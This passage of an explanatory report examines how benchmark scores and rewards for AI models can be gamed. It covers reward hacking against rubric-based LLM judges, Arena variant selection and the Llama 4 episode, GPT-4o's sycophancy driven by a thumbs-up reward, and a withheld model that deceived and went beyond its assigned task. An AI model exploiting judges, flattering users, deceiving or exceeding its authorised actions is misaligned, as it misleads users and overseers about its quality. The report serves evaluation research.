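| Judge's rating, with the doctors' rubric | 34.8% |

In this experiment, training and testing both used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, drew questions from the same source and, in the last row, had the same rubric authors. The comparison shows that rubrics made a better reward than ratings alone, but not how much of the higher score would remain with a different judge.

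By August 2026, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) described rubric-based reinforcement learning as a standard way to train models on tasks without checkable answers. Ai2's chat training, NVIDIA's GDPval teacher and Surge AI's document training are documented examples of this general approach.

### How often judges agree with experts

Labs have good reason to accept an imperfect judge, since they may otherwise have no training signal. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, points out that splitting quality into criteria makes it possible to check work that has no single right answer. Rubrics can also supplement checks done by a program. In one study in the survey, combining checkable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions gave better results than either alone.

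*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared the judgments of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with those of human graders in medicine and science. The models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that gives equal weight to criteria an answer meets and criteria it fails. This is about the same as the agreement between human experts on similar rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues gave model judges pairs of medical answers, one of which they had deliberately made worse. Judges of every size picked the better answer more often when they had a rubric, and the smallest judges improved most.

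These tests use a fixed set of answers. Training shifts a model's answers towards whatever the judge will accept, so agreement measured before training may not last.

### Answers that satisfy only the judge

Mahmoud and colleagues, also at Scale AI, tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with two different judges. Before training, the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of the three frontier models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both fields. The panel took no part in training. At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the judge had just begun to give credit, and worked out how much of that new credit all three panel members rejected:

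| Training judge | Field | New credit rejected by the whole panel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | stayed between 19% and 28% |

The judge was right about five times in six on ordinary medical answers, but by the end it was wrong about most of the improvements it was rewarding. A third of the mistaken credits went to answers that supplied only one of two things a criterion required. Another fifth went to answers that were on the right topic but never made the required claim.

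The effect appeared on HealthBench too. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although its training reward was still rising. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving until the end. This result casts some doubt on the size of the gains in *Rubrics as Rewards*, where GPT-4o-mini both provided the reward and graded the test. But the rival methods in that study also trained with GPT-4o-mini, so their scores may have been inflated too.

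Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, isolated the effect of a biased judge by adding the bias themselves. Their reward was the judge's ordinary score plus 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as particular words or praise for the answer itself. Training Qwen3-4B without the bonus raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training it with a bonus for self-praise instead lowered the score from 42.8 to 36.1.

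A similar experiment on instruction-following suggests that a second LLM judge may miss the damage. The model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7 on the strict version of IFBench, which a program grades, while the model trained without it scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, which uses a pairwise LLM judge, the model trained with the bonus scored slightly higher, at 10.5 compared with 8.5.

Models exploited the planted bias in six of Wang and colleagues' eight settings, starting between training steps 68 and 478. Exploitation began sooner when the rewarded feature was already common in good answers, because training reinforced the two together. If so, models should easily learn to exploit a judge's preference for length, since thorough answers are often long. The planted bonus was large and consistent, so the experiment shows how a bias can affect training, but not how strong real judges'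 biases are.

### When the rubric leaves something out

A better judge can't penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't mention. Mahmoud and colleagues had the frontier panel compare the answers of the medical model trained with the stronger judge to that model's answers before training. When the panel's three judges had the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%.

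On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. They were much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. The judges without a rubric may have had their own biases, but a bias towards long answers would have favoured the trained model.

The way the rubrics assign points may explain this. About 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted material. It is easier to list what a good answer should include than all the ways an answer can go wrong, but HealthBench's doctors wrote more balanced rubrics, with shares of 76% and 22.5%.

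Suppose a model considers adding a sentence that has a probability q of meeting a criterion worth w points, and a probability e of triggering a penalty of v points. Adding it raises the expected score if

qw > ev

If no penalty in the rubric covers the sentence, v is zero and the sentence is worth including if it has any chance of a match. Right-or-wrong scoring creates the same incentive to guess, but with a rubric the model can make dozens of guesses in one answer.

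Mahmoud and colleagues present this as a plausible cause, since they didn't train a model on a rebalanced rubric. Adding penalties may not be enough. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the criteria for common pitfalls from their model-written rubrics, the trained model's HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect the pitfall criteria were too generic, because writing useful ones requires anticipating the mistakes a model will make.

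Two other remedies change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, so the model never has a fixed list to exploit. This raised scores from a stronger outside judge by up to 3% on the hard part of HealthBench and 7% on ResearchQA, a set of research questions. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training.

### Adding up points or requiring every criterion

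HealthBench lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Other leaderboards use all-pass grading, which gives credit only if an output meets every criterion. If an answer has an independent 95% chance of meeting each of twenty criteria, it averages 95% when the points add up, but passes outright only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The chance of passing falls quickly as rubrics get longer:

| Number of criteria | 95% chance on each | 99% chance on each |
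|---|---|---|
| 11 | 57% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 55 | 6% | 58% |

All-pass grading also changes which improvements are worth making. Suppose an answer has a 95% chance of meeting each of nineteen criteria and a 50% chance of meeting the twentieth. Raising that last chance to 95% adds about 2 points to an average score, if all criteria count equally, but 17 points to the pass rate. If the answer also had only a 50% chance of meeting each of the other nineteen, the same improvement would still add about 2 points to the average but almost nothing to the pass rate. All-pass grading therefore rewards a lab for fixing the last faults in answers that are nearly perfect, much as pass^k does across repeated attempts.

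A score that counts only complete passes makes a poor reward for a model that is far from achieving one, because GRPO provides no training signal when every answer in a group scores zero. A lab may therefore do better by training on a score that gives partial credit, even when the leaderboard reports only complete passes.

GDP.pdf, which makes up 5% of the Intelligence Index, has 100 questions about long professional documents. One asks for the first five companies to offer paid bereavement leave. A footnote changes one company's date and removes it from the list, so a model that misses the footnote gets most of the list right but still gives a wrong answer. For this reason, *GDP.pdf* (Garre, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) ranks models by complete passes. In July 2026 the leader, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 30.7%. That figure understates how well models handle ordinary documents, because at least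 two frontier models had already failed each question.

All-pass grading doesn't discourage padding by itself. If a rubric lists only what an answer must contain, a model can pass by including everything that might be relevant. GDP.pdf's judge isn't given the source document, so it can't detect an invented detail unless a criterion rules it out. The experts who wrote the rubrics did prohibit some claims. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026), Surge AI's newer spreadsheet benchmark, goes further by adding "exclusivity" criteria, which fail a list that contains anything extra. Gemini 4 Argon has the top score on it, 38.3%.

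### Charging for length and false claims

HealthBench now has a length adjustment that sets a fixed price for extra text. OpenAI reports the adjusted score, and Artificial Analysis uses it as its headline figure:

adjusted score = score − 2.99 × (characters − 2,000) / 500

A reply loses 2.99 percentage points for every 500 characters above 2,000, and gains as much for every 500 below. LLMReference's *HealthBench* lists a raw score of 55.6 for a preview of GPT-5.6, whose replies averaged 1,764 characters. The length adjustment raises the score to the published 57.0.

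The length adjustment discourages unlikely guesses. If a rubric has eleven criteria that carry equal positive points, each is worth about 9 percentage points. Another 500 characters then raise the expected score only if they have at least a 33% chance of meeting one more criterion. Without the adjustment, any chance of meeting one would raise it. Oddly, a one-word reply that met no criteria would score about 12%.

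AlpacaEval estimated the effect of length from the judge's choices, whereas developers know HealthBench's length penalty in advance and could build it into a training reward. Neither correction accounts for whether the extra text is true.

Harvey LAB-AA does check for that. Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, built the original benchmark from long assignments with all-pass grading. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes one in which an agent reviews the documents for a $458 million acquisition and writes a memo that must meet all 57 criteria to pass. When Artificial Analysis first ran LAB-AA, its version of the benchmark, the leading model, Claude Fable 5, passed 14.2% of the tasks.

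Version 1.1 scores a task zero if the work contains a material hallucination, however well the work does on the rubric. One model compares the work with the source documents and lists possible false statements, with quotations as evidence. A second model then tries to dismiss each item on the list, and only the items it cannot dismiss count. Artificial Analysis made the change after Harvey's studies found that hallucinations were a main reason experts preferred one otherwise thorough answer to another.

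Suppose a memo has a 40% chance of meeting every criterion, and the agent adds an unnecessary claim with a 5% chance of being materially false. Under ordinary all-pass grading, the addition doesn't lower the expected score unless a criterion forbids it. Under the new rule, it lowers the expected score by 2 points. But as with AutomationBench's guardrails, the rule can't lower the score of work that already scores zero.

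The check also covers only facts about the case in hand, not citations of statutes and court decisions, so an invented precedent would not trigger the penalty. The best models now seldom trigger it. Artificial Analysis's current leaderboard lists 0.03 material hallucinations per task for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the rule affects at most about 3% of its tasks.

### Panels of judges

Judges may also favour answers from their own model family, a bias known as self-preference. A lab whose model was the only judge would then have an advantage unrelated to the quality of its work. Several leaderboards use three judges from different developers to reduce this risk. GDPval-AA uses one of the three for each comparison. In Harvey LAB-AA, models from OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic all grade every criterion, and Artificial Analysis averages their verdicts. Artificial Analysis looked for self-preference among the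 three and found very little.

If each judge added a bonus for models from its own family, averaging the three judges' scores would cut that bonus to a third. The three developers with judges on the panel would be roughly even, but they would all keep an advantage over developers without one, such as DeepSeek. Code2Video-AA, a test of video design, has no averaging to reduce such a bonus, because its only judge is Gemini 4 Argon, which is also one of the models being ranked.

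How a leaderboard combines the judges' verdicts also matters, especially with long rubrics. Suppose each judge wrongly fails 1% of the criteria that an answer meets. A perfect answer to a 55-criterion task then has only a 58% chance of a complete pass from any one judge. Harvey LAB-AA averages the judges' complete passes, so the expected score stays at 58%. If the judges voted on each criterion instead, and their errors were independent, the perfect answer would pass 98% of the time.

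The judges' errors are unlikely to be fully independent. Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many mistaken credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but that the two made the same kinds of mistake in almost the same proportions. A model that learns to exploit such a mistake in one judge may well be able to exploit it in the other two.

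## Human votes and the choice of which variant to release

A leaderboard can rank models by its users' votes instead of a language model's judgments. On Chatbot Arena, which opened in April 2023 and was later renamed LMArena and then Arena, anyone can type a request and get replies from two anonymous models. The user then votes for the better reply or declares a tie. Voters don't have to check a reply's facts or run its code, so the scoring rule rewards whatever makes people prefer one reply when they see two side by side.

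Labs can train on such votes or use them to decide which version of a model to release. Using votes to choose a version moves their models towards voters' tastes without any training.

### From votes to ratings

A simple win rate would favour a model that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength π. As Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain, the chance that model i beats model j is

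P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

Arena publishes the strengths on a logarithmic scale, where a lead of 400 points means ten times the strength. In terms of the published scores, the formula is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400))

A model rated 1,400 should win 64% of its votes against a model rated 1,300. With a 10-point lead, it should win 51.4%, a difference that few users would notice.

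Arena calculates the scores that make the recorded votes most likely, so it can rank two models that were never compared directly. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A leads C by 200 points and should beat it 76% of the time.

This inference assumes that all the votes come from the same mix of requests. But on Arena, English fell from over 80% of requests in April 2023 to about half in January 2025. Singh and colleagues simulated four models during a similar shift and found that retiring one halfway through changed the final ranking.

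### Adjusting for length and formatting

Human voters, like LLM judges, tend to favour long replies. In 2024 the organisers introduced style control, which adds terms for style to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + c₁ × (difference in length) + c₂ × (difference in headings) + …

Other terms cover lists and bold text. The fit estimates the models' strengths and the style coefficients together, but the ranking uses only the strengths, so it compares models as if their replies had the same style. Suppose two models are equally good, but one wins 55% of the votes solely because it writes longer replies. Ordinary Bradley-Terry scoring would put that model 35 points ahead. Style control would attribute the lead to length and rate the models equal. AlpacaEval's length correction works similarly.

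Arena has since applied the method to other biases. In May 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began counting votes from battles that start partway through an ordinary chat. Users in these battles favoured the model on the left. They also favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias.

Style control can correct only for features that someone has measured. A lab gains little from padding if the length term is accurate, but it can still win votes with flattery, emojis or a confident tone. Style control can also remove credit that a model deserves. If people prefer longer replies because they explain more, it attributes part of that advantage to length. The effects of style also vary between uses. In August 2025 Arena noticed that they were different for search than for chat, and went back to standard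 Bradley-Terry scoring as the default for its search leaderboard.

### Selection without training

A lab often finishes development with several candidate models, which may differ in training data or settings. Arena lets it collect public votes on them under codenames before release. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, appeared as "summit", according to Wikipedia's *Arena (AI platform)*. In a post introducing the platform, LMArena wrote that such tests help companies "experiment and learn about what to release publicly".

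As with checkpoints picked on a noisy benchmark, the best score among several equally good variants will tend to be too high. The size of this bias depends on the number of variants and on the standard error, which measures how far a rating typically strays from its true value by chance. After n votes against opponents of similar strength, the standard error is roughly 347/√n points, or 11 points after 1,000 votes. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected gains are:

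| Variants tested | Gain in standard errors | Gain with 1,000 votes each | Gain with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

These gains are pure luck, and they disappear if new voters rate the chosen model from scratch.

Real variants also differ in how much people like them, so part of the gain from choosing the top scorer lasts. Suppose the true ratings of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each measured rating has a standard error of 11. The best measured score will be about 46 points above the average. About 11 of those points are luck, but the other 35 would remain if new voters rated the variant. The lab has made its released model more appealing to voters without changing any weights. Whether the model is also more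 useful depends on why people preferred it.

### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

Singh and colleagues examined how labs use this opportunity. They combined several sources covering 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers, mostly from January 2024 to April 2025. To find unreleased models, they also collected 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and recorded the models' replies about their identity. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company that had entered its models in Arena and suspected that Arena was showing them to users less often than its rivals' models.

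Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard, all in the month before Meta released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Another 16 Meta variants on the leaderboard for image understanding brought Meta's total to 43. They found no private models from academic labs. The counts show that Meta had the chance to use votes to choose which variant to release, but Singh and colleagues couldn't see the variants' scores, so nobody outside Meta and LMArena can calculate how much Meta gained.

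*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two conflicting simulated estimates of the possible gain, about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve with an arbitrary spread, which determined the result. It put the true effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as fresh votes arrive. The 11-point estimate is close to the 14 points in the table above.

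Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment on the real leaderboard, submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling the organisers that they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena objected that the difference was statistical noise, since the confidence intervals overlap.

The 17-point gap between the two copies' scores could easily be chance, since the reported intervals imply a standard error of about 15 points for the difference. But best-of-N selection exploits this kind of noise. A lab that submitted both copies and published only the higher score would have gained a few places without improving its model.

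The researchers then compared two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B that had both done well in internal tests. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. A gap of 38 points is about 2.2 standard errors, so it probably reflects a real difference in voters' preferences as well as luck. LMArena regards such differences as a benefit of testing. It argues that any large boost "has to come from substantial model improvements" and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This argument holds only if the model that wins votes is also the best one for the people who will use it.

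The two sides also disagreed about whether private testing was fair. Singh and colleagues described it as an unstated policy open to a few preferred companies. LMArena replied that it had published its rules in March 2024 and that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Willison (2024) quoted a public statement in April 2024 that developers could test unreleased models anonymously, so the practice itself was publicly known. But LMArena also promised to state explicitly that every provider may test multiple variants, which suggests that the earlier rules had left this unclear.

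### Access to the votes and the requests

Private testing also gives a lab data. A company that serves its model through its own API sees every request Arena sends to that model. Companies whose models run on someone else's servers had to rely on public datasets or ask for 20% of the data from their models' battles. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with publicly released weights had received 29.7% combined. When Cohere ran three variants instead of one, its share of the requests rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

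LMArena objected to the figure of 8.9% that Singh and colleagues gave for open-source models, and said that open models took part in 40.9% of battles. Much of this disagreement is over definitions, because Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models separately from open-weight ones. The two groups add up to 38.6%.

Past requests help a lab prepare for later ones. Of the requests from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting close paraphrases. To see how much a developer could gain from this data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model by supervised fine-tuning, varying only the share of Arena data in the training mix. They then compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test, to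 check other abilities.

| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an LLM judge and no human votes, so the experiment can't show that a model would gain 112% on the leaderboard itself. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But a close correlation among ordinary models doesn't guarantee that a model trained for one test will gain as much on the other. Zheng and colleagues' null model, which gives every prompt the same reply, did well on a version of ArenaHard, but human voters would surely have rejected that reply.

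The experiment is a controlled comparison, so it is still good evidence that training on Arena data makes a model better at answering Arena-style requests. It gives weaker support to the claim that the gains are "highly specific", because a multiple-choice test of knowledge can't show whether the model also became more helpful in conversations outside Arena.

### What changed at Arena

Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three. Arena has adopted neither proposal. In its 2025 reply, LMArena instead promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in after release. It also promised to mark the models it had retired.

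Arena introduced the "preliminary" tag in September 2025. Under the current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), any released model that Arena had tested anonymously carries the tag until it has "enough" fresh votes. This rule covers more models than the 2025 promise but no longer specifies how many votes are needed. Developers may still test several variants. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes for each, unless the developer withdraws it earlier, and then reports the result to the developer privately. A developer cannot stop the test of a model that is already public.

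The tag marks a score that may be inflated, and fresh votes gradually reduce the inflation. If Arena pools the old and new votes, adding 2,000 fresh votes to 1,000 earlier ones would cut a lucky gain of 22 points to about 7. Dropping the earlier votes would remove the gain entirely, but the current rules don't commit Arena to doing so. The rules also don't require Arena to publish the number of variants, so readers can't estimate the inflation.

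These measures all address luck, so a lab can still choose the variant that voters like most. Arena regards that choice as a purpose of the service. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reported more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models.

Arena has also become stricter about whether the model it scores is the one released. A developer can now have a model ranked up to two weeks before its general release, but must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the score until it has tested the public version. Meta's release of Llama 4 had shown the need for such a rule, because the public model differed from the one ranked on Arena.

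### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025. In the announcement, it reported an Arena score of 1,417 for the mid-sized model, Maverick, which put the model second on the leaderboard. Meta disclosed in a note there that the score belonged to an experimental version optimised for conversation. The weights it released for download were from a different version.

Users soon noticed that the experimental version wrote long, chatty replies full of emojis, unlike the version they had downloaded. Meta responded that it experiments with many custom variants and that this one was optimised for chat and also did well on LMArena. A Meta executive separately denied that the company had trained Llama 4 on benchmark test sets.

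LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles and added the released version to the leaderboard, where it entered in 32nd place. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta had not interpreted LMArena's policy the way it expects developers to, and that Meta should have stated more plainly that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

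The fall from 2nd to 32nd is between two models from the same family, ranked on the same leaderboard at almost the same time, so it is much better evidence than a comparison between successive generations. Meta also stated in its own note what the experimental version was for. The ranks don't show how much of the gap came from extra training for conversation and how much from choosing among variants. The experimental version may have been the best of the 27 that Singh and colleagues counted, but no published scores confirm this.

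In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". LeCun hadn't led that team and was leaving on bad terms, so his account isn't neutral. But it fits what Meta had disclosed about Maverick. If he is right, the team also did this on other benchmarks, where it would be harder to detect. When a lab reports the best of several variants separately on each benchmark, there may be no single model that achieves all the scores in its results table.

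### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

Votes can have the same influence without a public leaderboard. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version was markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained what happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

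The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose a frank reply earns 0.8 from the main reward and 0.6 from user feedback, while a flattering one earns 0.6 and 0.9. The frank reply has the higher total as long as user feedback has less than two-thirds of the main reward's weight. Above that, training favours flattery, even though the main reward still scores it lower.

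Before release, the new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in A/B tests, in which some users got the new version and others kept the old one. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could confirm this. It released the new version because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

User approval therefore affected this model twice, as a reward during training and as a reason for releasing it. This made the A/B test a poor safeguard, because a model that has learned to please users will probably do well when users judge it. OpenAI admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. Arena's votes are also short-term, since a voter judges a reply on the spot and doesn't report later whether the advice worked.

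OpenAI described this mistake itself, so the motive and the sequence of events are better documented than in most cases. Its account doesn't show how much the thumbs reward contributed, because OpenAI made several changes at once. It found, for example, that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations could sometimes make the sycophancy worse.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat behavioural problems such as deception as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good.

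### A model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

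The model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) says it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond its assigned task. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that it had also become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to balance this against its unauthorised behaviour. Many leaderboards reward persistence. On AutomationBench, for instance, an agent that has achieved nothing so far loses no points by trying something risky.

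OpenAI had already made alignment a condition for using a model internally. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process" that a model must pass before staff can use it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company paused some of its training for two weeks after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and used the time to strengthen its alignment training and thresholds. A strong coding score can't make up for failing a blocking test, though it could offset a poor alignment score in an average. Similarly, readable code can't make up for failing one of FrontierCode's blockers.

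But a blocking test is also open to best-of-N selection. If an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and a lab tests ten such models independently, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Saving some tests for the final candidate would reduce this risk.

The decision shows that a lab can turn down a more capable model for reasons most leaderboards don't measure. But OpenAI was under unusual pressure at the time, so the case doesn't show that leaderboards have little influence in general. The company announced the decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Jackson gives OpenAI credit but argues that a private firm shouldn't be responsible for deciding whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

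Ten days later, on 8 October, Arena launched an Alignment Index, which ranks models on failures such as taking unauthorised actions and falsely claiming to have finished a task. The index uses real sessions in which users give agents tasks. If labs come to care about this ranking, they will have a public incentive to fix the kind of behaviour that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra.

Scores based on behaviour also have loopholes. Until 30 September, Arena's measure of how well agents respond to guidance counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. Under that rule, a model that needed 20 corrections and acted on 18 would score 90%, while one that needed two and acted on one would score 50%, even though it made far fewer mistakes. Arena now assesses every turn it can judge, so a model also gets credit for being right the first time.

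## Test settings and what labs choose to report

A benchmark score also depends on the test settings. The harness determines which tools a model can use and what it remembers from one step to the next. Most leading models also have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much they think before they act. Every test also has a budget. A lab can raise its score by changing these settings if the leaderboard leaves them open, but if the leaderboard fixes them, the lab has a reason to build models that do well under those settings.

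The clearest evidence comes from ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, because the foundation has published results for the same model under several settings.

### What o3's record cost

In ARC-AGI-1, the first version, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 in December 2024. According to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, the model scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. Each doubling of compute therefore added about 1.6 points on average.

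*OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) reports that the cheaper setting cost $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. OpenAI didn't disclose the cost of the other setting. If the cost rose in proportion to compute, that setting cost almost $2,900 per puzzle.

OpenAI had also trained the model on ARC-AGI-1's public training set. The set exists for that purpose, but training on it makes it harder to tell how well the model would have handled unfamiliar kinds of puzzles. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it confirmed to ARC Prize that the released model was different from the preview. Like the Arena score Meta reported for Llama 4, the record scores therefore came from a model that customers couldn't use.

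ARC Prize now shows cost beside score. On its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, lines connect a model's results at different levels of reasoning effort, so readers can see how much each extra point costs. In its 2025 results, ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 for $2.20 per task and the best competition entry at 24% for $0.20. A lab that uses a huge amount of compute to gain a few points can still claim the highest score, but readers can also see how much it cost.

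The foundation calculates costs from retail prices because it can't see what a lab spends on running its model. A lab can therefore improve its position on the chart by cutting the model's price, without changing the model.

### A score for using few actions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of simple games without instructions. A model has to discover the controls, the rules and even the goal by playing (*ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The foundation had ten people try each game and kept only the games that at least two of them completed.

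The score for each level compares the model's number of actions with a human baseline, roughly the median among people who completed the level:

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

A model that takes 40 actions on a level where the baseline is 20 scores 25%. The foundation stops a model at five times the baseline, when finishing the level would earn only 4%. A model can earn slightly more than full marks on a level by beating the baseline, but not on a whole game. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15.

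Only moves in the game count as actions, so this rule penalizes experimenting but not thinking. If the baseline is 20 moves and a model could finish in 20, one extra move lowers its score to 91%. An extra hour of reasoning doesn't change the score and shows up only on the cost axis.

Experimenting early in a game can still be worthwhile. A model that takes twice the baseline number of actions on the first of five levels loses 5 of the game's 100 points. It gains overall if what it learns raises its chance of completing the last level at human efficiency by more than 15 percentage points. The model can't make this calculation itself because, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) notes, it isn't told the scoring rule. Under Kalai and colleagues' open rubrics, it would be. Here only the lab knows the rule, so the model can adapt to it only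 through training.

### What the model may remember

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the official leaderboard at launch, 0.5%. The foundation gave each model the same short prompt and no tools, and carried only its visible replies forward to the next turn.

The foundation chose this minimal setup partly because of an experiment with custom harnesses. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on the full public set. On a variant of one game, TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one. On BP35, it scored 0% either way. The foundation concluded that success with a specially built harness doesn't transfer to new games, and that such a score partly measures the ingenuity of the harness's designers. But TR87 wasn't one of the three games the researchers were targeting, so their harness seems to have transferred to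 at least one new game.

In July, OpenAI objected that the official setup handicapped its models. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarises old messages instead of deleting them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

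The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 scored on the official leaderboard. But OpenAI's score came from the public games, while the leaderboard uses a "semi-private" set, which the foundation doesn't publish but has to send to labs' servers during a test. Even with the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the public games (13.3%) than on the semi-private ones (7.8%), so OpenAI's result doesn't establish which model was ahead.

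François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted OpenAI's objection. In his view, a harness built for the benchmark should not be allowed, but general settings that any customer can use are fair. He acknowledged that giving each provider different settings makes comparison less even, but thought this acceptable if the tester reports the settings and the cost.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the foundation tested it both ways. The Standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for the semi-private games (costs rounded to the nearest $100):

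| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
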